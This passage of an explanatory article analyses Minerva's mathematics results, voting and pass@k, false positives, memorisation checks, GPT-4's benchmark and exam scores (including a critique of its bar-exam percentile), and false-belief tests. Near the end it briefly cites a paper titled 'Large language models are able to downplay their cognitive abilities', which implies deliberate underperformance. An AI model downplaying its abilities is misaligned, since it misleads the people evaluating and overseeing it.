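solutions. With 40% against 20%, as in the example, this gives about 80. With 40% against 35% it gives about 1,500. The rule is cautious, and the correct answer often wins with far fewer. But it explains why the benefit of voting levels off, since the problems still undecided after a few dozen solutions are the close ones. On MATH, 64 solutions gave 97% of the accuracy that a very large number would have given.

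Voting nearly doubled the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's accuracy on MATH. One randomly drawn solution was correct for 21.8% of the problems, and the most common answer among 256 solutions was correct for 42.0%. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability, as OpenAI had done with Codex, gave only 23.8%.

Unlike pass@k, voting doesn't use the correct answer to choose a solution, so a user with enough computing power could get the same results. But it multiplies the computation by the number of solutions. As Lewkowycz and colleagues point out, it also works only on problems with a definite final answer, which rules out proofs and most open-ended scientific work.

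### The scores

The table compares the largest Minerva with the PaLM model it started from. MMLU-STEM consists of the 18 science, mathematics and engineering subjects in MMLU.

| Test | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% | 54.9% |
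| 272 undergraduate problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% | – |

The team collected the undergraduate problems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's online course materials. Over a third are about solid-state chemistry, and the rest cover subjects such as astronomy, differential equations and microeconomics. Contractors rewrote the problems so that each made sense on its own and had an answer that a program could check.

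The jump on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% is less abrupt than it looks. The 6.9% came from GPT-2, a model with less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters, in the 2021 paper that introduced the test. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, the latest model that OpenAI then offered to the public, and it solved 19.1% with one answer per problem. So by June 2022 outside developers could already use a model that scored almost three times the published record, which was out of date because recent models had no published results on the full test.

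Minerva's score of 50.3% is above the roughly 40% that a computer science doctoral student got on 20 of the problems, but far below the olympiad gold medallist's 90%.

The team also gave Minerva school exams. On Poland's national mathematics exam of May 2022, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 57%, matching the previous year's national average, and the largest version scored 65%. The team left out three questions that depended on graphs. On the usable questions from a 2019 GCSE paper, which British students take at about 16, the largest version got 38 of 46 marks. Questions from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges were mostly too hard for it.

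Arithmetic also improved. GPT-3 added five-digit numbers correctly about 10% of the time. The largest Minerva model added ten-digit numbers correctly over 80% of the time and 18-digit numbers over 20% of the time. Both models became less accurate as the numbers got longer, but Minerva's accuracy fell at much greater lengths.

### What size, further training and voting each added

Google ran the same tests on all three sizes, which lets readers separate the sources of the gain. These are the MATH scores.

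| Parameters | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

(The two smaller models voted among 256 solutions and the largest among 64.)

Making PaLM 63 times as large raised its score on the MATH benchmark by only about seven points, and the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM. Further training raised the largest PaLM's score by 25 points, and voting added another 17.

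The size of each contribution depends on the others, though. Further training added 13 points at 8 billion parameters and 25 at 540 billion. Increasing the size from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added seven points without further training, almost 20 with it, and 25 with both further training and voting. Larger models seem to gain more from the same technical text. The table probably also understates the effect of size, because the largest Minerva trained on less than a quarter as many technical tokens as the 62-billion-parameter version and still scored six points higher. The paper has no MATH score for PaLM with voting, so it doesn't show how much voting would have helped PaLM without the technical text.

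GSM8K has a score for the missing combination, PaLM with voting, which set the earlier record of 74.4%. Voting added 18 points to PaLM's score and 20 to Minerva's, while further training added two to four. Size mattered most, since the 8-billion-parameter PaLM had scored only 4.1%. These results make sense if grade-school problems mainly need careful reading and simple sums, which a large model learns from ordinary text, while competition problems also need methods that are rare outside technical writing.

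The effect of voting is harder to isolate on MMLU-STEM. For the one-answer scores, the model picked the most probable option, but for voting it wrote out its reasoning before choosing, so the 11-point gain reflects both voting and step-by-step reasoning.

To find out what a larger model does better, the team examined 216 problems that only one of the 8- and 62-billion-parameter Minerva models answered correctly by voting. The larger model was right on 201 of them, and the smaller model's most common failures on those were faulty reasoning (82) and miscalculation (70). In one problem, Jenny doubles her free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth, and the solver must find how many she made at the first. The smaller model halved 48 once and answered 24, while the larger one worked out that 48 = 2⁴ × n, so n = 3.

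Training on technical text also raised MATH scores without Google's private data. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) took Code Llama, an openly available model trained on program code, and trained it further on 55 billion tokens of public papers, web pages and mathematical code. Its MATH score rose from 4.5% to 18.0% at 7 billion parameters and from 12.2% to 25.0% at 34 billion. With voting, the 34-billion-parameter version reached 43.1%, about the same as a Minerva model nearly twice its size.

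### A solved problem

One MATH problem, from the second-hardest of the five levels, describes a particle whose position at time t is (3 sin(t/4), 3 cos(t/4)) and asks for its speed. Minerva began by noting that speed is the length of the velocity vector, and that velocity is the derivative of position:

velocity = (¾ cos(t/4), −¾ sin(t/4))

It then took the length of this vector:

speed = √(9/16 × cos²(t/4) + 9/16 × sin²(t/4)) = ¾ × √(cos²(t/4) + sin²(t/4))

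Because cos² + sin² always equals 1, the speed is ¾.

The official solution needs no calculus. The particle moves around a circle of radius 3, whose circumference is 6π, and completes a lap at t = 8π, so its speed is 6π/8π = ¾. Minerva found the same answer by a different route, so it can't have been reciting the official solution. It had to know the derivative of a sine and the identity for cos² + sin², and apply them correctly in the right order. The team chose this example for display, however, and the model's typical work is worse. Dyer and Gur-Ari found that about half of the mistakes in a sample were miscalculations, and the other half were steps that did not follow from earlier ones.

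### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Grading only the final answer also gives credit to solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked by hand the 62-billion-parameter model's answers to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each level. They estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, with rates of 15% and 30% at the two hardest levels. With 20 problems per level, one solution more or less moves a rate by at least five points, so only the overall pattern is reliable. Discounting 8% of the correct answers would lower that model's one-answer score only slightly, from 27.6% to about 25%.

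False positives are a much bigger problem with pass@k. The same model got at least one correct final answer in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, about twice its score with voting. The team examined 25 solutions to problems on which exactly one attempt in 256 had the right answer, and judged about 30% to be false positives. They gave two estimates of the share of problems the model could really solve within 256 attempts, at least 65% and at least 68%.

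One of these lucky solutions counts the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. The list has 226 numbers, and four of them are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), which leaves 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, rounded each result down to a power of ten, and used the exponents, 4 and 7, to calculate 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 and gave the correct answer, although the method makes no sense.

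The problem remained three years later. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check, step by step, solutions from openly available 2024 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found right answers with flawed reasoning in every model and on all three problem sets. Sampling more solutions and choosing among them did not make such cases noticeably rarer, and pass@k was again the most inflated measure. They also counted skipped steps as flaws, so their standard is stricter than Google's in some respects.

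*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts these cases into types. The perfect-cubes solution would be a "numerical coincidence", an unsound method that happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after confused or irrelevant work. Miracle steps are harder to explain as luck, and one hypothesis the paper tests is that the model has memorised the answer.

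### Checking for memorised problems

Some MATH problems are on the web, so Minerva's training data could have included them. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this in three ways, all with the 62-billion-parameter model.

To check for memorisation, Minerva's developers took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the vote among the model's answers was most decisive, because they expected memorised problems to be among them. They searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for passages that shared many words with each problem or its solution, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

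The Minerva team also rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, and compared its accuracy over 64 attempts before and after. In one version of the free-throw problem, Jenny makes three-pointers instead. In another, she triples her total each time and makes 54 at the third practice. Small rewordings and new numbers did not consistently lower accuracy. Larger changes, such as turning Jenny into a tennis player called Roger who serves aces, lowered it somewhat. The team says this may be because the new problems were harder.

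Finally, the team compared the model's solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had a close match to the official wording among the model's 256 attempts, and those solutions were mostly short, which left little room for different wording. Voting was about as accurate when the team removed the solutions most similar to the official ones.

A later experiment makes the rewording check more convincing. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added between one and 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems to the training text of small models. Those models scored better on the original problems, but when the wording or numbers were changed, their scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test. If Minerva had been relying on memory in the same way, its accuracy should have fallen sharply on the reworded problem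 about Jenny's three-pointers. But the largest of these models had 344 million parameters, and a model the size of Minerva might store a problem in a more flexible form. Google's check also covered only 20 problems.

The search covered the mathematical web pages but not the papers or the much larger collection of text on which PaLM first trained. But the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved only 4.4% of MATH after training on that collection, so it can't have memorised many usable answers from it. The Polish exam is independent evidence, since the team had collected its web pages by January 2022 and students sat the exam that May. None of the three checks covered the undergraduate problems, even though they came from a public website.

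Memorisation is a greater concern with later models. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that people discuss MATH test problems in several places online and that some are probably in its models' training data. It found no clear signs of memorisation but could not rule out subtle forms. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Alibaba's mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model accurately completed the text of more than half of the problems, and of 39.2% when given only the first 40%.

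This test can raise false alarms because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that models pass it far less often when more words are missing, but that a signal specific to the Qwen2.5 models remains after comparison with other model families. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds signs of MATH problems in the training data of four other small models, with contamination scores from 26.3% to 70.8%, against 14.8% for an older baseline model. Some of a later model's lead over Minerva on MATH may therefore come from problems in its training data.

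## GPT-4's scores beside those of the earlier systems

GPT-4 came out eight and a half months after Minerva. OpenAI's technical report compares it with GPT-3.5, the best outside language model under few-shot prompting, and the best outside system of any kind, including those with task-specific training.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside model, few-shot | Best outside system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
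| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% (U-PaLM) | 75.2% (Flan-PaLM) |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% (PaLM) | 65.8% (CodeT with GPT-3.5) |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 57.1% | 58.8% (Minerva) | 87.3% (fine-tuned Chinchilla) |
| DROP | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM) | 88.4 (QDGAT) |

(DROP asks questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic, and its score measures how far an answer overlaps with a reference answer. U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM are versions of PaLM with further training.)

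On HumanEval, GPT-4 leads PaLM by 41 points, GPT-3.5 by 19 and CodeT by one. PaLM is a weak baseline here. Codex had solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt in 2021, and Codex-S 37.7%, but neither appears in the few-shot column because it covers only models from outside OpenAI. CodeT is a method that outside researchers applied to GPT-3.5. The model writes both programs and tests, and CodeT uses the tests to choose a program, much as AlphaCode did with its invented inputs. So GPT-3.5 could already produce a correct program for about two thirds of the problems, and CodeT could identify it. GPT-4 solved about as many in one attempt, which matters a great deal to a programmer who wants a quick answer but is only weak evidence that earlier systems could not produce such programs.

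GPT-4's lead on MMLU is more solid, at 11 to 16 points depending on which earlier score it is compared with. It got 13.6% of the questions wrong, less than half of GPT-3.5's 30%, and came within about three points of expert level. OpenAI also machine-translated the questions, and in 24 of the 26 languages it considered, GPT-4 beat the best earlier score in English.

On DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, GPT-4 scored below QDGAT, a network designed for such questions. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, GPT-4 scored 87.5%, slightly above PaLM's 85.1%.

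GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 was smaller on everyday requests than on most of the tests. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service, and asked people to compare the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. The raters preferred GPT-4's response for 70.2% of the prompts.

### The jump on GSM8K

GPT-4 scores 92%, 33 points above the 58.8% that OpenAI's table lists for Minerva, which gave one answer per problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues had also published a score of 78.5%, which Minerva reached by majority voting over 40 answers, and GPT-4 leads that by 13.5 points. GPT-4 leads Chinchilla by less than five points, but Chinchilla had fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the task and a second model to rank its answers.

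Comparing single answers is the fairest way to judge the models, because voting among several answers would probably have raised GPT-4's score too. But the higher figures are a better measure of what machines could already do. Before March 2023, systems with enough computing power or enough practice solved roughly four in five grade-school word problems.

GPT-4's training data also included problems that OpenAI added from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. They made up a tiny fraction of the data, and OpenAI left some of the sets' problems out, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular one. OpenAI recommends treating the 92.0% on GSM8K as something between a true few-shot score and a score with full task-specific training.

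Earlier results suggest that training on the benchmarks' own training problems explains only a small part of GPT-4's higher scores. GPT-3 solved 33% of GSM8K's test problems after fine-tuning on the full training set, and fine-tuning on MATH's training problems did not improve the smallest Minerva's score. But those models were weaker, and a stronger one may learn more from the same problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because that would take a version of GPT-4 trained without those problems.

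The GPT-3.5 column also has a problem, because several models go by that name. Its 57.1% is also lower than the 63.1% that Google researchers had got from the 2022 version of Codex, a closely related model, by giving it eight worked examples.

OpenAI's technical report gives no GPT-4 score for MATH, the test on which Minerva had made the biggest advance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later looked for a result from the March 2023 model on the hardest MATH problems and could not obtain one. At the end of May 2023, OpenAI published MATH results for a specially trained version of GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. That version wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Majority voting gave 69.6%, and a second model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, chose correct solutions for 78.2%. Minerva had reached 50.3% by voting over 64 solutions. The comparison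 favours GPT-4 somewhat, because OpenAI had moved the other 4,500 test problems into its training data.

### Exams that GPT-4 did and didn't improve on

OpenAI also gave both models many exams written for people, without training them for any particular exam. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt contained solved examples with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing. The models wrote each free-response answer once, and contractors with relevant experience graded the essays. These are some of the results, with the percentile among human test takers where OpenAI gives one.

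| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (400 points) | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| US biology olympiad semi-final, 2020 (150 points) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| AP Calculus BC (graded 1 to 5) | 1 (0th–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Language (graded 1 to 5) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
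| AP English Literature (graded 1 to 5) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| GRE Writing (6 points) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AMC 10, school mathematics contest (150 points) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12, the version for older students (150 points) | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

(AP exams are American school exams at the level of a first university course. The GRE is an admission test for graduate study.)

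Of the 34 results OpenAI lists, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26, the same on seven and worse on one. In three of the ties (art history, environmental science and psychology), GPT-3.5 already had the top grade.

GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 only on AMC 10, and by a single question. The contest has 25 questions worth six points each, so GPT-4's 30 points mean five correct answers and GPT-3.5's 36 mean six. Each question has five options, so guessing would also get about five right. On AMC 12, GPT-4 got ten right and GPT-3.5 got five. Before training on human feedback, GPT-4 did better on AMC 10 (28%) than on AMC 12 (20%), the reverse of the final model's order. With so few questions, the scores show little except that GPT-4 was still poor at contest problems. It did earn a respectable grade in calculus, where GPT-3.5 had got the lowest possible grade.

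OpenAI calculated the Codeforces ratings by testing each model on ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem, and simulating each contest 100 times. In each simulation, it adjusted the rating as if the model kept repeating the same performance, until the rating stopped changing. A model that solved nothing ended at zero, which happened in about half of the simulations, so GPT-4 must have averaged nearly 800 in the other half. In their best contests, GPT-4 reached about 1300 and GPT-3.5 about 1000. Even so, GPT-4's average was far below AlphaCode's estimated 1238. On LeetCode, a site of practice problems for programmers, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, while GPT-3.5 solved 12, 8 and none. Like Codex, GPT-4 did well on short tasks with clear instructions but poorly on tasks that required finding a method.

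GPT-4's exam essays also earned no higher grades than GPT-3.5's, which is surprising for a language model. The AP grades are coarse and could hide a small gain, but the GRE Writing score did not improve either.

Most of GPT-4's ability on the exams came from learning to predict text, not from the later training on human judgements. It averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions before that training and 74.0% after it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before the training on human judgements and improved a lot with it.

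### The bar exam, before and after GPT-4

The exam result that drew most attention had a precursor. At the end of December 2022, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave a GPT-3.5 model the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. In one sample question, a train hits a man's car at a crossing and he sues the railroad. A resident who was not there that day is willing to testify that trains always whistle before that crossing when she is at home. The test taker must decide whether the court can admit her testimony. (It can, as evidence of a routine practice.)

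Bommarito and Katz gave the model no solved examples. They ran 107 practice exams with different prompts and settings, and the best prompt asked it to rank its three most likely answers. The model's first choice was right 50.3% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, the average student gets 68%, and passing takes roughly 60%. The model scored at about the passing level on evidence and torts (wrongs such as negligence), but only 35% on criminal law. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time, which suggests that the deliberately confusing options caused many of the errors. Fine-tuning on 200 more questions made it worse.

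Both researchers had worked on related problems for years and had not expected so high a score. They thought it quite possible that a language model would pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 passed in less than three. People who had read their paper had less reason to be surprised in March than people who saw only the headline.

Bommarito and Katz then worked with the legal technology company Casetext to run GPT-4's exam for OpenAI. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) lists the multiple-choice scores as 45.1% for GPT-3.5 and 75.7% for GPT-4. The gain is 25 to 31 points, depending on which GPT-3.5 result is used. OpenAI's percentiles, which rise from the 10th to the 90th, make the gain look larger, partly because human scores cluster in the middle and partly because of the test-takers used for comparison.

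The body that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced GPT-4's reported 90th percentile to unofficial charts from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July and tend to score lower, so he estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
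|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(His summary gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the people who passed.)

For first-time takers, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve:

percentile = Φ((score − mean) / standard deviation)

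Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The mean for first-time takers is 287.6, and his table implies a standard deviation of about 35, which he inferred from New York's pass rate and pass mark. GPT-4's 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, and Φ(0.3) is about 62%. GPT-3.5's 213 is 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, or about the 2nd percentile. The correction lowers both models' percentiles and shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 60. GPT-4 still passes comfortably, since the most common pass mark is 270.

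The assumptions are rough, but the criticism of the February comparison doesn't depend on them, because the July figures come directly from an Illinois chart. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion.

Martínez also reran the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. It scored 70.9% with a bare prompt and 79.5% with worked examples, so the choice of prompt alone changed the score by almost nine points. He had less confidence in the score for the written half. Some of the original researchers, who were lawyers but do not report training as bar examiners, graded the essays. They used no official marking guide and compared the essays with good answers from Maryland whose own scores were unknown. At first they also knew which essays were the model's. GPT-4's flat results on the AP and GRE essays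 are another reason to treat the bar essay score with caution.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

To look for contamination, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random runs of 50 characters, and searched for them in the training text. It flagged any question with at least one match, scored GPT-4 again without the flagged questions, and reported the lower score.

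The check flagged none of the bar exam questions and 39% of the LSAT questions. GPT-4 did worse on the flagged LSAT questions (64% correct) than on the others (84%). In AP English Literature, its multiple-choice score fell from 73% to 60% without the flagged questions, but only about ten questions were left, so the drop could be due to chance. On most exams the difference was small, and removing the flagged questions raised some scores and lowered others.

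GPT-4's lead is less clear on HumanEval. The check flagged a quarter of its problems, and without them GPT-4's score drops from 67.0% to 65.6%, just below the 65.8% that CodeT got on the full set. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench were in the training text and left the benchmark out, so readers can't compare GPT-4 with PaLM on the tasks where Google had shown steady improvement with model size.

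Like OpenAI's check on GPT-3, this search could miss paraphrases. It also ignored the answers, so a new question that quoted a well-known passage could produce a match. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, quotes other researchers' warning that contamination may have inflated the bar exam result, and that this is hard to determine because the training data is secret.

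Questions written after the training data ends are a better test. Most of GPT-4's data stops in September 2021, with a small amount of later material. Several of OpenAI's exams are newer, and the results vary a great deal:

- In the free-response sections of the 2022 AP exams, GPT-4 earned 85% of the marks in biology, 73% in statistics and 50% in calculus.
- In the 2022 local round of the US chemistry olympiad, it got 36 of 60 questions right, compared with GPT-3.5's 24.
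- In the 2022 AMC 10 and the recent Codeforces contests, it did badly.

The AP and chemistry results are good evidence that GPT-4 could answer questions it had never seen. The contest results are harder to interpret. A model might do well on old contests through memory alone, as DeepMind's check on AlphaCode suggested, but the new contests may also have been too hard for GPT-4. Telling these explanations apart would require scores on contests of similar difficulty from before September 2021, which OpenAI does not give.

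### GPT-4 beside later models

Epoch AI has compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Few tests can measure both steps, because the ones on which GPT-3 scored reasonably were nearly useless by 2025, when OpenAI's o4-mini solved 99% of HumanEval. So Epoch chose different tests for each step, favouring well-known ones on which the earlier model had struggled. Both steps look dramatic on these tests, but choosing them this way almost guarantees large gains.

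A measure from the research group METR avoids this. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first step took about 34 months and the second about 29:

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every 6.6 months

log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every 6.2 months

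By this measure, GPT-4 was in line with a fast trend. But two steps can't show whether progress was smooth in between, and METR had to measure GPT-3 on tasks it could barely begin.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. No later model has led for nearly as long. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4's long lead shows how far OpenAI was ahead of its competitors in 2023, but not how far GPT-4 exceeded what anyone should have expected. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models trained to reason at length.

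## Which of GPT-4's abilities were new in kind

Many of the abilities that struck people in March 2023 had no standard score, such as explaining a funny photograph or working out what a character in a story believes. Three questions help to sort the new abilities from the improved ones:

- Had any earlier system done the same thing above chance?
- If so, did that system need help that GPT-4 did not, such as training on the task, solved examples in the prompt or many attempts?
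- Did the improvement let people use the system for something new?

An ability is new in kind only if the answer to the first question is no. The other two questions matter because an older ability may have been useless until it improved.

Whether an ability of GPT-4 counts as new depends on how narrowly it is described. Probably no earlier system had explained a photo of a phone with a monitor cable plugged into it, but Flamingo had answered questions about images. Any ability can be made to look new or old by describing it more narrowly or more broadly, so the sensible level of detail is roughly the one researchers use when they build tests, such as "answers questions about pictures" or "tracks a character's false belief".

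### Images and visual jokes

GPT-4 takes prompts that mix text and images in any order and replies in text. Flamingo had done this in April 2022, so image input was not new in kind.

It is less clear whether explaining visual jokes was a new kind of ability. In one example from OpenAI's technical report, a smartphone seems to have a VGA connector, the bulky blue plug used by old computer monitors, in its charging port. A close-up shows that the plug is a novelty casing around an ordinary phone charger connector. GPT-4 described the panels one by one and said that the humour came from the absurdity of plugging a large, outdated connector into a small, modern phone. In another example, a caption about the beauty of the Earth from space appears above a picture of chicken nuggets arranged like a world map, and GPT-4 explained the mismatch.

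GPT-4's ability to explain jokes in pictures may have been new. PaLM had explained written jokes and Flamingo had described pictures, but none of the earlier systems covered here had been shown doing both at once. The evidence for GPT-4 is a handful of examples that OpenAI picked, as Google had picked PaLM's jokes, and nobody had tested Flamingo on the same pictures.

GPT-4's technical report has no scores on image tests like the 16 that DeepMind used for Flamingo. The closest it comes is comparing GPT-4's exam results with and without images. Of the 34 results, 25 were the same, seven were better with images and two were worse. The biggest gains were on AMC 12, where GPT-4 got ten questions right instead of eight, and on the quantitative part of the GRE, where it scored 163 instead of 157. This is a weak test of vision, because some exams contain no images, and for free-response questions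 OpenAI described the images in words for both versions.

OpenAI did not open image input to the public when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so most people could not yet use this new ability.

### Following plain instructions

GPT-3 continues text. Someone who typed "Summarise this article" might get a summary, or might get a list of similar requests, since both are plausible continuations. Users got round this by writing prompts that looked like documents, often with a few solved examples. OpenAI removed much of the need for this with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it described in March 2022. The training had three steps:

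1. People wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. People ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score.
3. OpenAI adjusted the first model by reinforcement learning so that its responses earned higher scores.

The reward model turns rankings into scores with a formula like this one, where r(A) is the score of response A:

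P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible.

Given pictures of several pages of the InstructGPT paper, GPT-4 correctly described the three training steps shown in a diagram. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, on conversations, and used human feedback for GPT-4 too. By March 2023, people had been able to give ChatGPT plain instructions for three and a half months, so GPT-4's ability to follow them was not new in kind, and earlier systems had needed no special help to do it.

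OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own, deliberately difficult tests of factual accuracy. GPT-4 also produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI, companies that tried GPT-4 before its release found it easier to build products that might have been possible with GPT-3.5, but that nobody had pursued because GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to the wording of prompts. OpenAI had an interest in reporting this, but it is a plausible account of how improving an old ability leads to new uses.

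### What a character in a story believes

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong about the world, an understanding they call "theory of mind". In one task, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. A child who understands other minds will say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate, even though the child knows it contains popcorn. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. The child is asked where John will look for it.

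Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Each task had eight versions. One contained a false belief, and three were near copies in which the belief was true, for example because Sam looks in the bag first. The other four repeated these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Two prompts followed each version, one to check that the model knew what was in the bag and one to ask what Sam would think. A model passed a task only if it got all 16 prompts right.

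| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-1, GPT-2, older GPT-3 models, Bloom | 0% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003, November 2022) | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2023) | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% |

GPT-4's score is about that of six-year-old children in past studies.

If the model had two possible answers to each prompt and guessed, it would pass one task in about 65,000. The 20% that two earlier models managed is far above that, so the ability was not new in kind. The strict scoring also makes the gain look more abrupt than it may have been. If a model gets each prompt right with probability q, and its errors are independent, then:

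chance of passing a task = q¹⁶

With q = 90% this gives about 19%, and with q = 98% it gives about 72%, so a drop in the error rate from about 10% to 2% is enough to explain most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Errors on similar prompts probably come in clusters, in which case both models got fewer prompts right than this suggests. Earlier GPT-3 models had some success on easier versions. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that GPT-3 models scored at most 60% on a different false-belief test, on which people scored 90% to 100%.

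Whether GPT-3.5 was tracking beliefs at all is a separate question. Kosinski's first version, from February 2023, had fewer controls, and he concluded from it that the best model then available matched nine-year-olds. The same month Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of the stories and ran them on GPT-3.5. These are the probabilities it gave to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag, when the sensible answer is popcorn or at least not chocolate:

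| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes about the cat. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 answered "the basket" with 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat to the box himself. The model seems to have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place. Typing errors in the prompt could also change its answers. Ullman at first reported another error with the transparent bag, then found that an extra space in his prompt had caused it.

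Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table rather than learned to multiply. This argument is persuasive about GPT-3.5 but applies less well to GPT-4, because the later version of Kosinski's paper includes controls much like Ullman's changes. GPT-4 said "popcorn" 99.6% of the time in the story where a cousin tells Sam what is really in the bag, and it was right 88.5% of the time in the story where Sam looks inside before reading the label. But GPT-4 still failed a quarter of the tasks, and the version Kosinski tested was three months newer than the one OpenAI had released in March.

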